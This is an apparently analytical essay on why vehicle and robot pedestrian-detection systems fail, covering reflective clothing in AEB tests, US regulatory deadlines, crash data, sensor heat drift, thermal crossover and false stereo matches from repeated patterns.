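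ADAC determined a separate reference speed for each car, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the six cars, because those with higher reference speeds faced a harder task. The tests are better suited to measuring the effect of clothing, since each car is compared with itself. If a car stops for a child dummy in dark clothes and then hits the same dummy in reflective ones, the change of clothing plainly affected its response.

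IIHS had found much the same in a study published in January 2025. Its researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) toward an adult dummy crossing the road at night. The dummy wore plain black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips, and the researchers ran the tests on an unlit road and under two levels of street lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run.

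Those percentages cover all outfits, not just reflective clothing. The Honda and the Mazda performed poorly at night overall, but they also slowed less for reflective strips than for plain black clothing, the opposite of what people buying reflective clothing would expect.

The American motoring club AAA tested four more cars at 25 mph, by day and by night, with the dummy in ordinary and in high-visibility clothing. In AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, Greg Brannon, AAA's head of automotive research, calls recent improvements promising but the results with high-visibility clothing mixed. In a report quoted by Streetsblog USA (2025), AAA advises people not to rely on the car alone to detect pedestrians.

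Three organisations, testing different cars on different tracks, all found that some systems perform poorly when pedestrians wear reflective clothing. The effect seems well supported, but I would not use these tests to estimate how common it is across all cars, because the 13 models were not chosen at random.

### Why reflective clothing might hide a person

ADAC suspects that the fault lies in the software that classifies road users and thinks the sensors are probably fine. If so, an update could fix many cars already on the road. Auto24 adds that reflectors placed low on the body caused the problem. David Kidd, who led the IIHS study, suggested the moving strips probably confused the sensors. Designers put strips on the arms and legs because human drivers quickly recognise the rhythm of a walking body, and the software may not use that cue.

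The tests show that changing a pedestrian's clothing changes the result, but not why. ADAC's vest and workwear both reflect light, so reflective material alone can't be the whole cause. Compared with the vest, the workwear presumably has more reflective material, covers the limbs and has some strips lower down. With the child, ADAC added both reflective clothing and a satchel, and a satchel changes the child's outline as well as its brightness.

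Overexposure is one possible explanation. Reflective tape sends light back towards its source, and a car's camera sits close to the headlamps. ISO 20471, the international standard for high-visibility clothing, sets a minimum brightness for the tape at several angles between lamp and viewer. At 1.5 degrees, roughly the angle for a camera and headlamp 80 cm apart and a person 30 metres away, that minimum is about 600 times the brightness of trousers that reflect 5% of the light. If a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons and the camera sets its exposure so that the tape just avoids saturating it, the trousers produce only about 16 electrons per pixel, as few as on a dimly lit street. If the camera exposes for the trousers instead, the tape saturates and its white patch may spread into neighbouring pixels.

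This could also explain why low reflectors are worse. A low beam points slightly downwards. From a lamp 65 cm above the road, with a drop of 1%, the upper edge of the bright zone is only about 35 cm high at 30 metres. A strip around the shin is then in full light while a vest gets much less. (On the kerb side, the beam rises and lights more of the body, so this would depend on where the person is.)

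A software explanation fits just as well. Roads are full of reflective objects that a car should not brake for, such as signs, marker posts and cones. A system designed not to brake for them may mistake several bright bars near the ground for a marker post. Alternatively, the training images may contain few people dressed this way.

Some fairly cheap experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Testers could cover the strips with matt tape without changing the rest of the outfit, or move one strip from ankle to chest. Carmakers can record the raw images, so they could also paint out the strips digitally and run the same detector again. If the detector then finds the person, the body was visible in the image and the strips caused the earlier miss. If it still finds nobody, the exposure probably destroyed the information needed to detect the person. Neither ADAC's results nor those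 from IIHS are enough to tell which explanation is right.

Whatever the answer, ADAC tells pedestrians to keep wearing reflective clothing because it makes them much easier for human drivers to see. Auto24 reports the club's view that this benefit far outweighs the risk from the software. That seems right while a human is driving and the AEB is only a backup, but it would be less clear for a road worker surrounded by self-driving cars.

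### The delayed US rule

FMVSS 127 would make night tests compulsory in the United States. The Department of Transportation issued it in 2024 and gave large carmakers until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to 1 September 2031, and moving the deadline for small manufacturers and companies that finish or alter vehicles from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA titled its announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the extension is still a proposal with 60 days for comments. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts a final rule.

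NHTSA's main reason is poor performance. Preliminary tests of 2025 models indicate that current systems have difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had progressed less than expected. NHTSA also asks for evidence on whether the requirements are practicable and how dangerous unexpected braking is. The announcement gives no pass rates, so it is unclear how far the typical car falls short of the standard.

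Cathy Chase heads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance groups. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. She points out that carmakers already had more than five years, 90% of new cars have some form of AEB, and the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. She also cites NHTSA's estimate that the rule would save hundreds of lives a year, and asks the agency not to weaken its requirements.

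The 90% figure does not help her much, because a car with AEB may still not stop for a pedestrian at 60 km/h on an unlit road, as the Honda and the Mazda show. Her better argument is that a deadline exists to make carmakers improve things they would otherwise leave alone, so weak results are to be expected before it arrives.

Both sides seem to agree that many current systems are not good enough at night, but they disagree about whether carmakers can fix them by 2029. The Subaru and Mercedes results suggest that production cars can do well in some difficult cases, which counts against the view that the technology is not ready. But the Subaru had to stop from only 40 km/h. FMVSS 127 requires cars to avoid all contact at speeds up to 65 km/h, so even a car that succeeds in 95% of runs would fail the standard.

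Unexpected braking is also a reasonable concern, because a system made more sensitive to pass the night tests may brake more often when nothing is in the way. The 2024 text includes two false-alarm tests that partly reduce this risk. The car drives over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, and must not brake hard in either. These tests cover only a few of the things on a road that can look like an obstacle.

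Neither deadline would require tests with reflective clothing. The dummy in the US tests wears a black shirt and blue trousers, and Hesse notes that the required European scenarios don't include reflective clothing either.

### Crash records

Crash statistics are needed to determine whether AEB prevents crashes on real roads, because track tests only show whether a car stops for a dummy. In a 2022 analysis of nearly 1,500 crashes, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared rates of police-reported pedestrian crashes for 2017–2020 models with and without pedestrian AEB. The rate was 27% lower with AEB, and the rate of crashes that caused injuries was 30% lower.

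The effect depended on the light:

| Light at the time of the crash | Reduction in pedestrian crash risk with AEB |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with street lighting | 33% |
| Dark, without street lighting | No difference found |

The lack of a measured benefit on unlit roads is roughly what the physics of dim light would predict, and it is the strongest field evidence that darkness matters. But unlit roads also tend to be faster, and Cicchino also found no benefit where the speed limit was 50 mph or more. A car at 90 km/h needs about 52 metres to stop, twice the distance at 60 km/h, so it could still reach a pedestrian too fast even if the system detected them at a reasonable range. The study may also have missed a small benefit, because splitting the crashes by light leaves fewer in each group.

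The cars in the crash data are also old by now, and Brannon describes real improvement since then. Crash data always lag because a model has to be on the road for years before enough pedestrians have been hit. Track tests are therefore the main evidence of how a 2026 car performs on an unlit road.

Cars that avoid every dummy in daylight tests prevent only about a third of real crashes, partly because real pedestrians appear later, from more directions and in front of faster cars. AEB also made no measurable difference when the car was turning. Crash records rarely show whether the system missed the person, detected them too late or braked as hard as it could, so these percentages are not detection rates.

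### Two investigations

Investigators can sometimes recover what the software detected in an individual crash. In March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at night as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the impact.

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. At 44 mph, the car was then about 110 metres away and could have stopped in about 35. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between these several times. It discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it kept failing to predict that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. When the software determined that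 a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for another second, as Uber had programmed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its system was driving.

The lidar and radar had detected the pedestrian, so darkness was not the main cause of the crash, though an investigator who knew only that it happened in the dark would probably have blamed it. This is one reason to take ADAC's suspicion about classification seriously, although a case from 2018 is no evidence about the six cars in its test.

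By contrast, NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving points to the sensors. The latest published stage is the engineering analysis of 2026, after which the agency can ask for a recall or close the case. NHTSA has not yet established a defect.

The nine crashes in that analysis are weak evidence of how often the system fails. NHTSA collected them because visibility was poor, and there is no matching count of how many times the same software drove through glare or fog without trouble. The case is important because the crashes show a pattern of cameras losing performance without a timely warning.

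FMVSS 127 partly addresses that pattern by requiring AEB to monitor itself for malfunctions, including a loss of performance from a blocked sensor, and to alert the driver. NHTSA's November proposal would add a procedure to check this. Glare is harder to fit under this requirement because the camera is neither broken nor blocked.

*ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, a page by 4activeSystems, the company that made the dummies, describes how ADAC drove several new cars at the company's targets in a hall that can produce heavy rain and dense fog. The testers can repeat the same fog for every car, which removes the main objection to including bad weather in a standard.

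### What a pass proves

A car that passes one of these tests has avoided a particular dummy in particular clothes, at a stated speed and under stated lighting. The result rules out a system that does not work at all and allows a fair comparison between cars. A pass under UN Regulation 152 is slightly weaker evidence, because a car may fail up to 10% of its pedestrian runs and still gain approval.

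A test result may not hold under other conditions, and ADAC's test is the clearest evidence of this. All six cars detected the child in dark clothing, but almost all of them failed when the child wore a reflective jacket, which most people would have expected to make detection easier. Repeating the dark-clothing test a thousand times would have reduced uncertainty about that condition, but only testing a different one could reveal the problem with the jacket.

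The tests are also public, so engineers can tune their software to them, which is partly the purpose of a standard. But a system tuned to detect a black shirt and blue trousers may detect that outfit better than the clothes other pedestrians wear, so a failure outside the standard scenarios is more informative than another pass within them.

The largest omission from these tests may be a realistic background. Euro NCAP's protocol keeps the track clear of other vehicles, people and roadside objects for three metres on either side of the car's path to prevent abnormal sensor readings, except for the parked cars in the child scenario. This makes the test repeatable, but it also makes the dummy stand out against empty asphalt, with no brick wall or fence behind it and no crowd walking past.

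## Heat and cold in the sensor and the scene

On a summer afternoon, a camera behind the windscreen of a parked car can reach 60 °C while the street in front of it is at 30 °C. The camera's own temperature affects its measurements wherever it points. The street's temperature barely affects an ordinary camera, but it can hide a person from a thermal one.

Sensors also heat themselves. Adamczyk, Liberadzki and Sitnik (2018) switched on an industrial camera in a room at a steady 24 °C, and its body warmed by about 20 °C (*Temperature Compensation Method for Digital Cameras in 2D and 3D Measurement Applications*).

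Most published measurements of warm or cold sensors are in electrons, pixels or millimetres rather than numbers of missed people. Counts of missed people exist mainly for thermal cameras pointed at warm scenes.

### Dark current

Heat releases electrons inside a pixel even when no light reaches it. The pixel collects them just as if photons had released them, as *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors* (2014) explains. Engineers call this leakage dark current. It grows roughly exponentially with temperature:

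*D(T) = D₀ × 2^((T − T₀) / T_d)*

where *D₀* is the dark current at a reference temperature *T₀*, and *T_d* is the number of degrees of warming that doubles it.

Dark current in the sensor described in *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor* (2026) doubles every 7.2 °C, according to the manufacturer. Warming from 20 to 60 °C would double it 5.6 times, multiplying it by 47. *Multispectral CCD-in-CMOS Time Delay Integration imager for high resolution Earth observation* (2021) reports a measured doubling interval of 8.3 °C for another sensor, which would give a factor of 28 over the same temperature range.

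The effect of a 47-fold rise in dark current depends on the starting level. A typical pixel in the GIGAPYX sensor collected 35 dark electrons per second at 35 °C, which implies about 8 per second at 20 °C and 390 at 60 °C. On the 5-lux street from the section on darkness, light produces 14 electrons in a pixel during a 10-millisecond exposure. At 60 °C, heat adds about 4 more, and their random variation lowers the signal-to-noise ratio only from 2.9 to 2.7. In daylight, when each pixel collects thousands of electrons, the effect would be negligible.

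Longer exposures collect more dark current, and some pixels leak much more than others. In the GIGAPYX sensor, the spread between pixels was about half the typical value. If that proportion holds at 60 °C, a 100-millisecond exposure adds about 39 electrons to a typical pixel, and many pixels differ from this by 20. This produces a fixed speckle stronger than the random noise. Software can subtract the speckle but needs a stored pattern for roughly the right temperature.

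At room temperature, each pixel of the Earth-observation sensor collects 10,200 dark electrons per second, or about 100 in 10 milliseconds, which is seven times the light signal from the dim street. This dark current is more than a thousand times that of the GIGAPYX sensor at 20 °C, so the choice of sensor can matter much more than the heat. Both are specialised scientific devices, so a carmaker would need the figures for its own camera.

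Cooling a sensor reduces its dark current, but only up to a point. In the camera tested in *High-Precision Photometry with a scientific CMOS Camera* (2025), a faint glow from the sensor's amplifiers dominated below 0 °C, and further cooling helped little. This limit matters to astronomers, who expose for minutes, but hardly at all to a robot that takes ten images a second.

### Losing focus

Heat can blur an image by lengthening the parts that hold the sensor at the right distance behind the lens. A typical plastic expands by about 70 millionths of its length per degree, so a 10 mm holder grows by 28 micrometres when it warms by 40 °C. With an f/1.8 lens, light from a single point then spreads over a disc about 16 micrometres wide, or about five pixels if each is 3 micrometres wide. A pedestrian 50 metres away is about ten pixels wide at a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so the blur mixes much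 of the body with the background. This example is close to a worst case, because designers can combine materials so that their expansions partly cancel.

*Assessing the Influence of Temperature Changes on the Geometric Stability* describes phone cameras whose images went out of focus as the phones warmed up from their own heat. According to *Realistic Image Degradation with Measured PSF* (2018), defocus from expanding plastic parts is a central question for every maker of car cameras. The paper proposes measuring a lens's blur and adding it to simulated driving scenes in increasing amounts, so that developers can find how much blur makes their software start to fail.

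Blur harms detectors. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) applied 25 settings of simulated blur to driving images, and the stronger ones drastically reduced detection. The performance of detectors that use a stereo pair degraded severely even when only one of the two cameras failed. A survey, *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024), cites a result in which simulated lens defocus lowered the average precision of Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector.

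These scores cover objects in general, not just pedestrians, and the blur came from software. Each step from a hot camera to a missed pedestrian is plausible, but nobody in these studies heated a camera and counted the people its detector missed. That experiment would need little more than a climate chamber with a window and a screen showing street scenes.

### Stereo cameras that shift out of alignment

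Stereo software assumes that the two cameras still point in the directions measured at the factory. Uniform thermal expansion causes little error. An aluminium bar that holds the cameras 10 cm apart grows by about 0.09 mm when it warms by 40 °C, which changes a measured distance of 10 metres by about 1 cm.

Uneven expansion is more serious because it turns the cameras. At a focal length of 800 pixels, a turn of 0.036 degrees shifts one image sideways by half a pixel. A mount 20 mm wide turns that far if one side expands 13 micrometres more than the other.

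The effect on distance follows from the stereo formula, *Z = fB/d*. A small error *δd* in the disparity changes the distance by *fB/d²* times *δd*. Replacing *d* with *fB/Z* gives

*δZ ≈ Z² δd / (fB)*

Depth error grows with the square of the distance, so a unit that passes a check at close range can still be badly wrong farther out. With a focal length *f* of 800 pixels, a camera spacing *B* of 0.1 m and a disparity error of half a pixel, the depth error is 0.1 m at 4 m and about 0.6 m at 10 m.

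The direction of the error also matters. The robot stops early if the software places a worker 0.6 m too near, but if it places them 0.6 m too far away, the robot may keep moving when they are already inside the detection zone.

Averaging many images does not remove this error. If the half-pixel error were random, averaging 100 independent measurements would cut the resulting error at 10 metres from 0.6 m to 6 cm. But a turned camera gives the same half-pixel error in every image, so the average is as wrong as a single measurement. *Why Having 10,000 Parameters in Your Camera Model is Better Than Twelve* (2019) makes this point about two small commercial depth cameras, where even a calibration error of 0.05 pixels produces a lasting error of about 0.6 cm at 2 metres. For this reason, the IEC specification for stereo safety cameras requires suppliers to allow for constant errors separately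 from random ones when they set the margin around the detection zone.

In the warm-up test by Adamczyk and colleagues, the image moved by an average of 0.3 pixels horizontally and 1.1 pixels vertically. The horizontal error would cancel if both cameras in a pair drifted equally, but if only one drifted, the distance estimate in the example above would be wrong by almost 0.4 m at 10 m. Vertical drift does not change the disparity directly, but the software searches for each point along a single row, so it compares the wrong rows.

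Drift in the field has other causes too. *RoboCap* (2026), which describes a wearable camera unit for training robots, reports misalignment across a sample of 150 units in use and attributes it to both mechanical and thermal stress. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists vibration, thermal expansion and settling parts as the causes in production vehicles. Neither paper separates the share due to heat or reports how many people the system missed because of drift.

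### Warm-up drift in time-of-flight cameras and lidar

Heat changes the delays in the electronics of time-of-flight cameras and lidar, which shifts the distances they measure. The change is fastest just after the sensor turns on.

In *Experimental Procedure for the Metrological Characterization of Time-of-Flight Cameras*, Pasinetti, Nuzzi and colleagues (2023) left three cameras off for at least four hours, then pointed each at a flat white target 2 metres away for two hours. The readings from two industrial cameras made by Basler took at least 50 minutes to settle. Those from the third camera, Microsoft's Azure Kinect, were stable from the start. *Evaluation of the Azure Kinect* had found that the same model needed an hour to settle, but its reading rose by only 2 mm in that test, so the disagreement matters little for detecting people.

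Lidars behave similarly. *Non-Repetitive Scanning LiDAR Sensor for Robust 3D Point Cloud Registration* reports that one lidar's readings drifted by about 2 cm in its first 24 minutes. In *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017), another lidar's readings fell by more than 5 mm in 15 minutes and then rose until the 41st minute, so a correction that assumes steady drift in one direction would have failed.

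A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2 cm in about a hundredth of a second, and any sensible safety margin is larger than 2 cm. Uncorrected errors can be much larger. *Joint Temperature-Lasing Mode Compensation for Time-of-Flight LiDAR Sensors* cites an older laser sensor whose readings of a target 6 metres away differed by 40 cm between 21 and 45 °C. The simple infrared sensor from Pepperl+Fuchs described earlier has errors similar in scale, shifting by 5 mm per degree.

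Cold could directly cause a lidar to miss a person by weakening its signal, especially if the person is wearing a dark coat, which reflects little light. *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* reports a test of this effect in a car-sized climate chamber. Between 0 and −30 °C, the brightness of the echo from a target fell by only 1.3%, and the number of laser points on it did not change significantly. This is reassuring, but the target was a 1.5-metre square that reflected half the light, and a person in dark clothing at the edge of the sensor's range would be harder to detect.

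### Radar

A radar chip transmits less power and amplifies the echo less when it is hot. Texas Instruments (2020) gives expected figures for its AWR2243 car radar chip with the settings meant for 25 °C. As the chip temperature rises from −40 °C to 140 °C, the transmitted power drops from about 23 milliwatts to 11, and the receiver's gain falls by almost 7 decibels, a factor of five in power.

The range falls proportionally less than the power because radio waves spread out on the way to a person and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. Halving the transmitted power therefore shortens the range by only about 17%. Lower gain weakens most of the noise along with the echo, so it matters mainly when the software compares the echo with a fixed threshold. In that case, the lower power and gain together would cut the range by 44%. The figures are design expectations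 over an extreme temperature span, and the chip also has settings for hot conditions that raise the power at 140 °C to about 17 milliwatts.

Measurements confirm that heat affects radar, but they don't show how much it affects detection. In *Adaptive Internal Calibration for Temperature-Robust mmWave FMCW Radars*, Salami, Bahmani and colleagues (2025) recorded the signal from a small 60 GHz radar as its chip varied between 30 and 45 °C. Signal strength followed temperature closely at all three antennas, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 in magnitude. It rose with temperature at one antenna and fell at the other two, so a single correction for the whole chip would make at least one of them worse. These correlations don't show how large the changes were, because even a tiny change can produce a high correlation. The room contained no moving targets, so the experiment didn't measure how often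 the radar would miss people.

### When a person is as warm as the background

*Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) measures how clearly a pedestrian stands out in a thermal image by the contrast-to-noise ratio, which can be written as

*CNR = R × ΔT / σ*

where *R* is the change in the camera's output per degree, *ΔT* the temperature difference between pedestrian and background, and *σ* the camera's noise. If the difference shrinks from 10 °C to half a degree, the ratio falls twentyfold, however good the camera is.

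Rock, sand and asphalt heat up in the sun and cool slowly after dark. In the morning and again in the evening, their temperature can pass that of a person's skin or clothing, which is called thermal crossover. In *WiSARD* (2023), a set of images for wilderness search and rescue, a detector using the thermal image completely missed people on a rocky coast, while one using the ordinary colour image found them with high confidence.

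Clothing also affects detection because the camera measures the outer surface of a coat, not the body underneath. In cold weather, the surface of a well-insulated coat can be almost as cold as the air, so mainly the face and hands stand out. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, name heavy clothing and warm surfaces as two situations where contrast collapses and the detector loses the person.

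*Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (Burke, Rashman and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest counts by time of day, from a test in Tanzania where students posing as poachers hid in open woodland. The researchers flew a thermal camera over them on a drone, and software looked for person-sized patches among the hottest 1% of pixels. The table totals the results from a height of 70 metres.

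| Time of day | Flights | People found | All detections, including false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early morning, about 7:30 | 2 | 28 of 33 (85%) | 46 |
| Mid-afternoon, about 16:10 | 1 | 3 of 23 (13%) | 187 |
| Evening, about 19:00 | 4 | 29 of 62 (47%) | 569 |

Hot ground, rocks and branches caused many of the false alarms, and the ground could stay nearly as warm as a person for several hours after midday. The afternoon heat therefore increased both missed detections and false alarms, and no change to the threshold would have fixed both.

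The difference between morning and afternoon is large, but the afternoon result comes from a single flight. The students also hid in different places each time, and Burke and colleagues kept no detailed weather records. The method exaggerates the problem because it can only find people who are among the hottest things in view. A person who is clearly cooler than the ground also contrasts strongly with it, and a neural network could learn to use that contrast.

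Warm scenes are still difficult for networks. *Pedestrian Detection in Thermal Images using Saliency Maps* (2019) describes daytime as harder than night for thermal cameras, whereas night is harder for ordinary cameras. *Illumination and Temperature-Aware Multispectral Networks for Edge-Computing-Enabled Pedestrian Detection* (2021) selected street images that were darker and warmer than average. A basic network that combined colour and thermal images had a miss rate of 39% on the night images in this set. The paper used the brightness of the thermal images to estimate warmth, so the result cannot be tied to a particular air temperature.

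Some of the loss comes from training. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a detector trained in one range of air temperatures did worse in others, and training on a mixture restored its accuracy. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) presents a dataset for traffic lights that was recorded in all four seasons for this reason. More training cannot help when the person and the background are equally warm, but a colour camera or radar can.

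Cold can also interfere with the optics. On one of the evening flights in Tanzania, the images looked hazy, although observers on the ground saw no mist. Burke and colleagues suspect that moisture had condensed on the lens because it was cooler than the surrounding air. The same could happen to any camera or lidar taken out of a cold shed on a humid morning.

### Correction, self-checks and shutdown

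The usual remedy for sensor drift is to measure it in advance and store a correction for each temperature. Heindl, Pönitz and colleagues (2019), in *Spatio-thermal depth correction of RGB-D sensors*, did this for a depth camera that projects an infrared pattern. They varied its temperature from 10 to 35 °C and measured at distances of 0.4 to 1 metre. The correction cut the typical distance error from 16 mm to 2.2 mm and requires no extra hardware except a temperature sensor on the housing.

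A stored correction works only if the sensor behaves the same way each time it warms up. In the cameras that Adamczyk and colleagues tested, the image did not return to its original position after a cycle of heating and cooling, and repeating the cycle gave a different result. The researchers had to take one camera apart and mount its lens and sensor separately on granite before a stored correction worked. It then cut the vertical error from 0.58 to 0.09 pixels. Few farm robots will have cameras mounted this way, so a stored correction for an ordinary camera may leave much of the drift in place.

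Stereo systems can instead recalibrate themselves using the images they capture. The system in *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* tries several vertical shifts between the two images and keeps the one that produces the most matches. Horizontal errors are harder to find, because a sideways turn of one camera looks much like the whole scene moving nearer or farther away.

*TESO* (2026), a method for tracking such turns, had a precision of 0.12 degrees for the sideways turn on recordings from trucks, five times worse than for the other two directions. In the 10-cm stereo camera from the earlier example, an error of that size would shift distances at 10 metres by about 2 metres. On another set of driving recordings, *TESO* reached 0.025 degrees after its developers corrected errors in the reference calibration, which would still shift those distances by about 0.4 metres.

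Radar chips can adjust their own circuits as they warm up. Texas Instruments (2024) notes that gain still varies somewhat from chip to chip after this adjustment, and that the product designer has to allow for it. The simplest precaution for any of these sensors is to let the machine warm up before anyone works near it.

Correction can fail unnoticed, so a safety device also needs a check. The IEC specification, which includes tests at 0 and 50 °C, requires a stereo safety camera to detect within five seconds any drift that would reduce its detection capability below the stated value. The device must then lock out, which keeps the machine stopped. One way to detect drift is to keep a reference object in view at a known distance. The check must be very precise, though, because the misalignment that causes an error of 0.6 m at 10 m in the example camera changes the measured distance to an object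 2 m away by only 2.5 cm.

Thermal shutdown is a last resort that mainly protects the electronics. By the time a camera switches off at 80 °C, it has about seven times the dark current it had at 60 °C, and its focus may have shifted long before. To protect people, a designer has to set a lower limit, based on the temperature at which detection becomes unreliable. Finding that temperature requires counting the people the detector misses as the sensor heats up, which most of these studies don't do.

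## Repeated patterns and false depth in stereo cameras

A repeating pattern can make stereo cameras double or halve a distance, even when they are perfectly aligned and the light is good. The software matches a stripe, slat or tile in one image with a neighbouring copy in the other, and calculates the distance from the wrong pair. By comparison, heat can make the cameras misjudge a distance of 10 metres by about half a metre.

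### How the software matches two images

To measure the distance to a point, the software takes a small patch around it in the left image, perhaps 9 pixels wide and 9 high, and looks for the same patch in the right image. It only has to search along one row, because aligned cameras show a point at the same height in both images. At each possible shift *d*, it subtracts one patch from the other pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up:

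*C(d) = Σ [L(x, y) − R(x − d, y)]²*

where *L* and *R* are the brightness values in the left and right images and the sum runs over the patch. The shift with the lowest total is the disparity, and *Z = fB/d* turns it into a distance.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates the method on random speckle, where every patch is distinctive. Real surfaces are often harder to match. On a blank wall, no shift fits clearly better than the others. *The Role of Cyclopean-Eye in Stereo Vision* (2025) explains that a repeating pattern has several excellent matches, all but one of them false. The blank wall is the easier problem because the software can at least detect that no match stands out.

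### The false distances

Suppose a flat surface faces the camera at distance *Z*, with a pattern that repeats sideways every *p* metres. In the image, one repeat is *fp/Z* pixels wide. Shifting the pattern by a whole number of repeats leaves it looking the same, so the matching cost is about equally low at each of those shifts, as Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, also note. The true disparity is *fB/Z*, so the candidates are

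*d_k = fB/Z + k fp/Z = f(B + kp)/Z*

for whole numbers *k*. Putting each one into the distance formula gives

*Z_k = fB/d_k = Z × B/(B + kp)*

The true match is *k* = 0. Positive values place the surface too near and negative ones too far away. The focal length cancels out, so a longer lens does not change the false distances, although it may reveal small differences between the copies.

In this example, a robot has two cameras 0.1 m apart, each with a focal length of 800 pixels, and a detection zone that reaches 3 m. A person stands 2 m away in a jacket with vertical stripes that repeat every 0.05 m. The table lists the candidate matches for the jacket and for a wall 4 m away with slats at the same spacing.

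| *k* | Jacket: disparity | Jacket: distance | Wall: disparity | Wall: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 pixels | Infinite | 0 pixels | Infinite |
| −1 | 20 pixels | 4 m | 10 pixels | 8 m |
| 0 (true) | 40 pixels | 2 m | 20 pixels | 4 m |
| +1 | 60 pixels | 1.33 m | 30 pixels | 2.67 m |
| +2 | 80 pixels | 1 m | 40 pixels | 2 m |

If the software picks *k* = −1 for the jacket, it places the person at 4 m, outside the detection zone, and the robot keeps moving.

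A complete miss is less likely because the person's head and hands are not striped, so a robot that stops for any object the size of a head should still stop. A miss is more likely when the torso fills the view at close range or when something hides the head.

The jacket is also curved, so on a round torso 30 cm across, stripes sewn 5 cm apart appear 4.9 cm apart in the middle of the chest and 3.3 cm apart near the sides. The false distance therefore falls from about 4 m in the middle to about 3 m at the sides, and the false matches fit slightly worse than the true match. In poor light, image noise could outweigh that difference.

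The wall causes the opposite error if the software picks *k* = +1, because the wall then appears at 2.67 m and the robot stops for a phantom object. *Mitigation of Repetitive Pattern Effect of Intel RealSense Depth Cameras D400 Series*, an undated Intel guide by Zhao, Nie and colleagues, describes the typical errors as distances that are too short or missing, which can make a machine react to "ghost objects". It does not mention distances that are too long, perhaps partly because some of these cameras have lenses only about 5 cm apart, and the formula gives false far matches only when the pattern repeats at intervals no wider than the distance between the lenses.

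Phantom objects also occur on roads, but their causes are harder to identify. Subaru's *EyeSight Warranty Extension* covers stereo cameras that need replacing after owners report "phantom braking". This is poor evidence that repeated patterns cause the braking, because a new camera of the same design would have the same matching ambiguity.

### Which patterns matter

Zhao and colleagues list fences, wire grids, ventilation louvres, window blinds and industrial pipes as repeated patterns. The camera maker RealSense adds airport poles, floor drains and small floor tiles. Each pattern's effect on a camera depends on the spacing of its repeats relative to the spacing of the camera's lenses.

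If a fence 10 m away has a picket every 12 cm, cameras 10 cm apart can place it too near, at 4.5 m, but never too far away. Cameras 30 cm apart, a common spacing in vehicles, can also place it too far away, at 17 or 50 m. Designers use wide spacings to reduce ordinary depth errors, but wide spacings also add false matches.

A brick wall could cause a similar error in a car's stereo cameras. A British brick and its mortar joint are 22.5 cm long, so cameras 30 cm apart could place a wall 10 m away at 40 m or 5.7 m. This fits Subaru's warning that its braking may not activate for a wall with a brick pattern, although the manual gives no reason and also warns about walls with no pattern.

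Large repeats can also cause false alarms. With cameras 10 cm apart, a row of identical boxes 40 cm wide on a shelf 10 m away could appear at 2 m. Floor tiles can cause the same error. Although the floor recedes from the camera, each row of the image shows a strip of floor at one distance, so the tiles repeat evenly along it. If the camera is 1 m high and the software estimates half the true distance to a patch of floor, the patch appears to be half a metre above the ground.

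The direction of a repeated pattern matters because stereo matching searches along an image row. With cameras side by side, vertical stripes, slats and posts cause false matches. Horizontal stripes don't change along the row, so they are as hard to match as a blank wall. Turning the camera on its side swaps the two problems. Turning it 45 degrees makes the stripes appear 1.4 times as far apart along the search line, which changes the false distances but doesn't remove them.

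False matches fit most closely when the surface faces the camera, because on a slanted wall the farther copies look smaller. In the *Supplemental Material* to their study of stereo test images, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) accordingly define the hazard as highly repetitive texture along the search line with almost no perspective distortion. They also list texture too fine for the sensor, which the camera records as a coarser, false pattern called moiré. This pattern can differ between the two images and cause wrong matches.

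### Checks that reject doubtful matches

A uniqueness check compares the best match with the second best and discards the pixel if the two are too similar. In a demonstration by Zhao and colleagues, doubling the required difference replaced a region of false depth with a blank one. They caution that the result depends heavily on the scene and the other settings.

Whether the check protects people depends on how the controller treats missing depth. If it treats missing depth as free space, a person who would otherwise have been measured at 4 m goes undetected. Treating missing depth as a possible obstacle is clearly safer for people, but the robot will then stop for window blinds and white walls, which may make it impractical in some buildings.

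The check can also fail if the true match is missing. If a post hides part of the jacket from the right camera, a false match may score clearly better than any other candidate and pass.

Limiting the search has a similar weakness. A designer could make the software ignore disparities below 27 pixels, which correspond to distances beyond 3 m. All the remaining candidate matches for the striped jacket would then lie inside the zone, so the robot would stop. But the limit would also exclude the true match for the slatted wall, leaving the software with only false matches to choose from.

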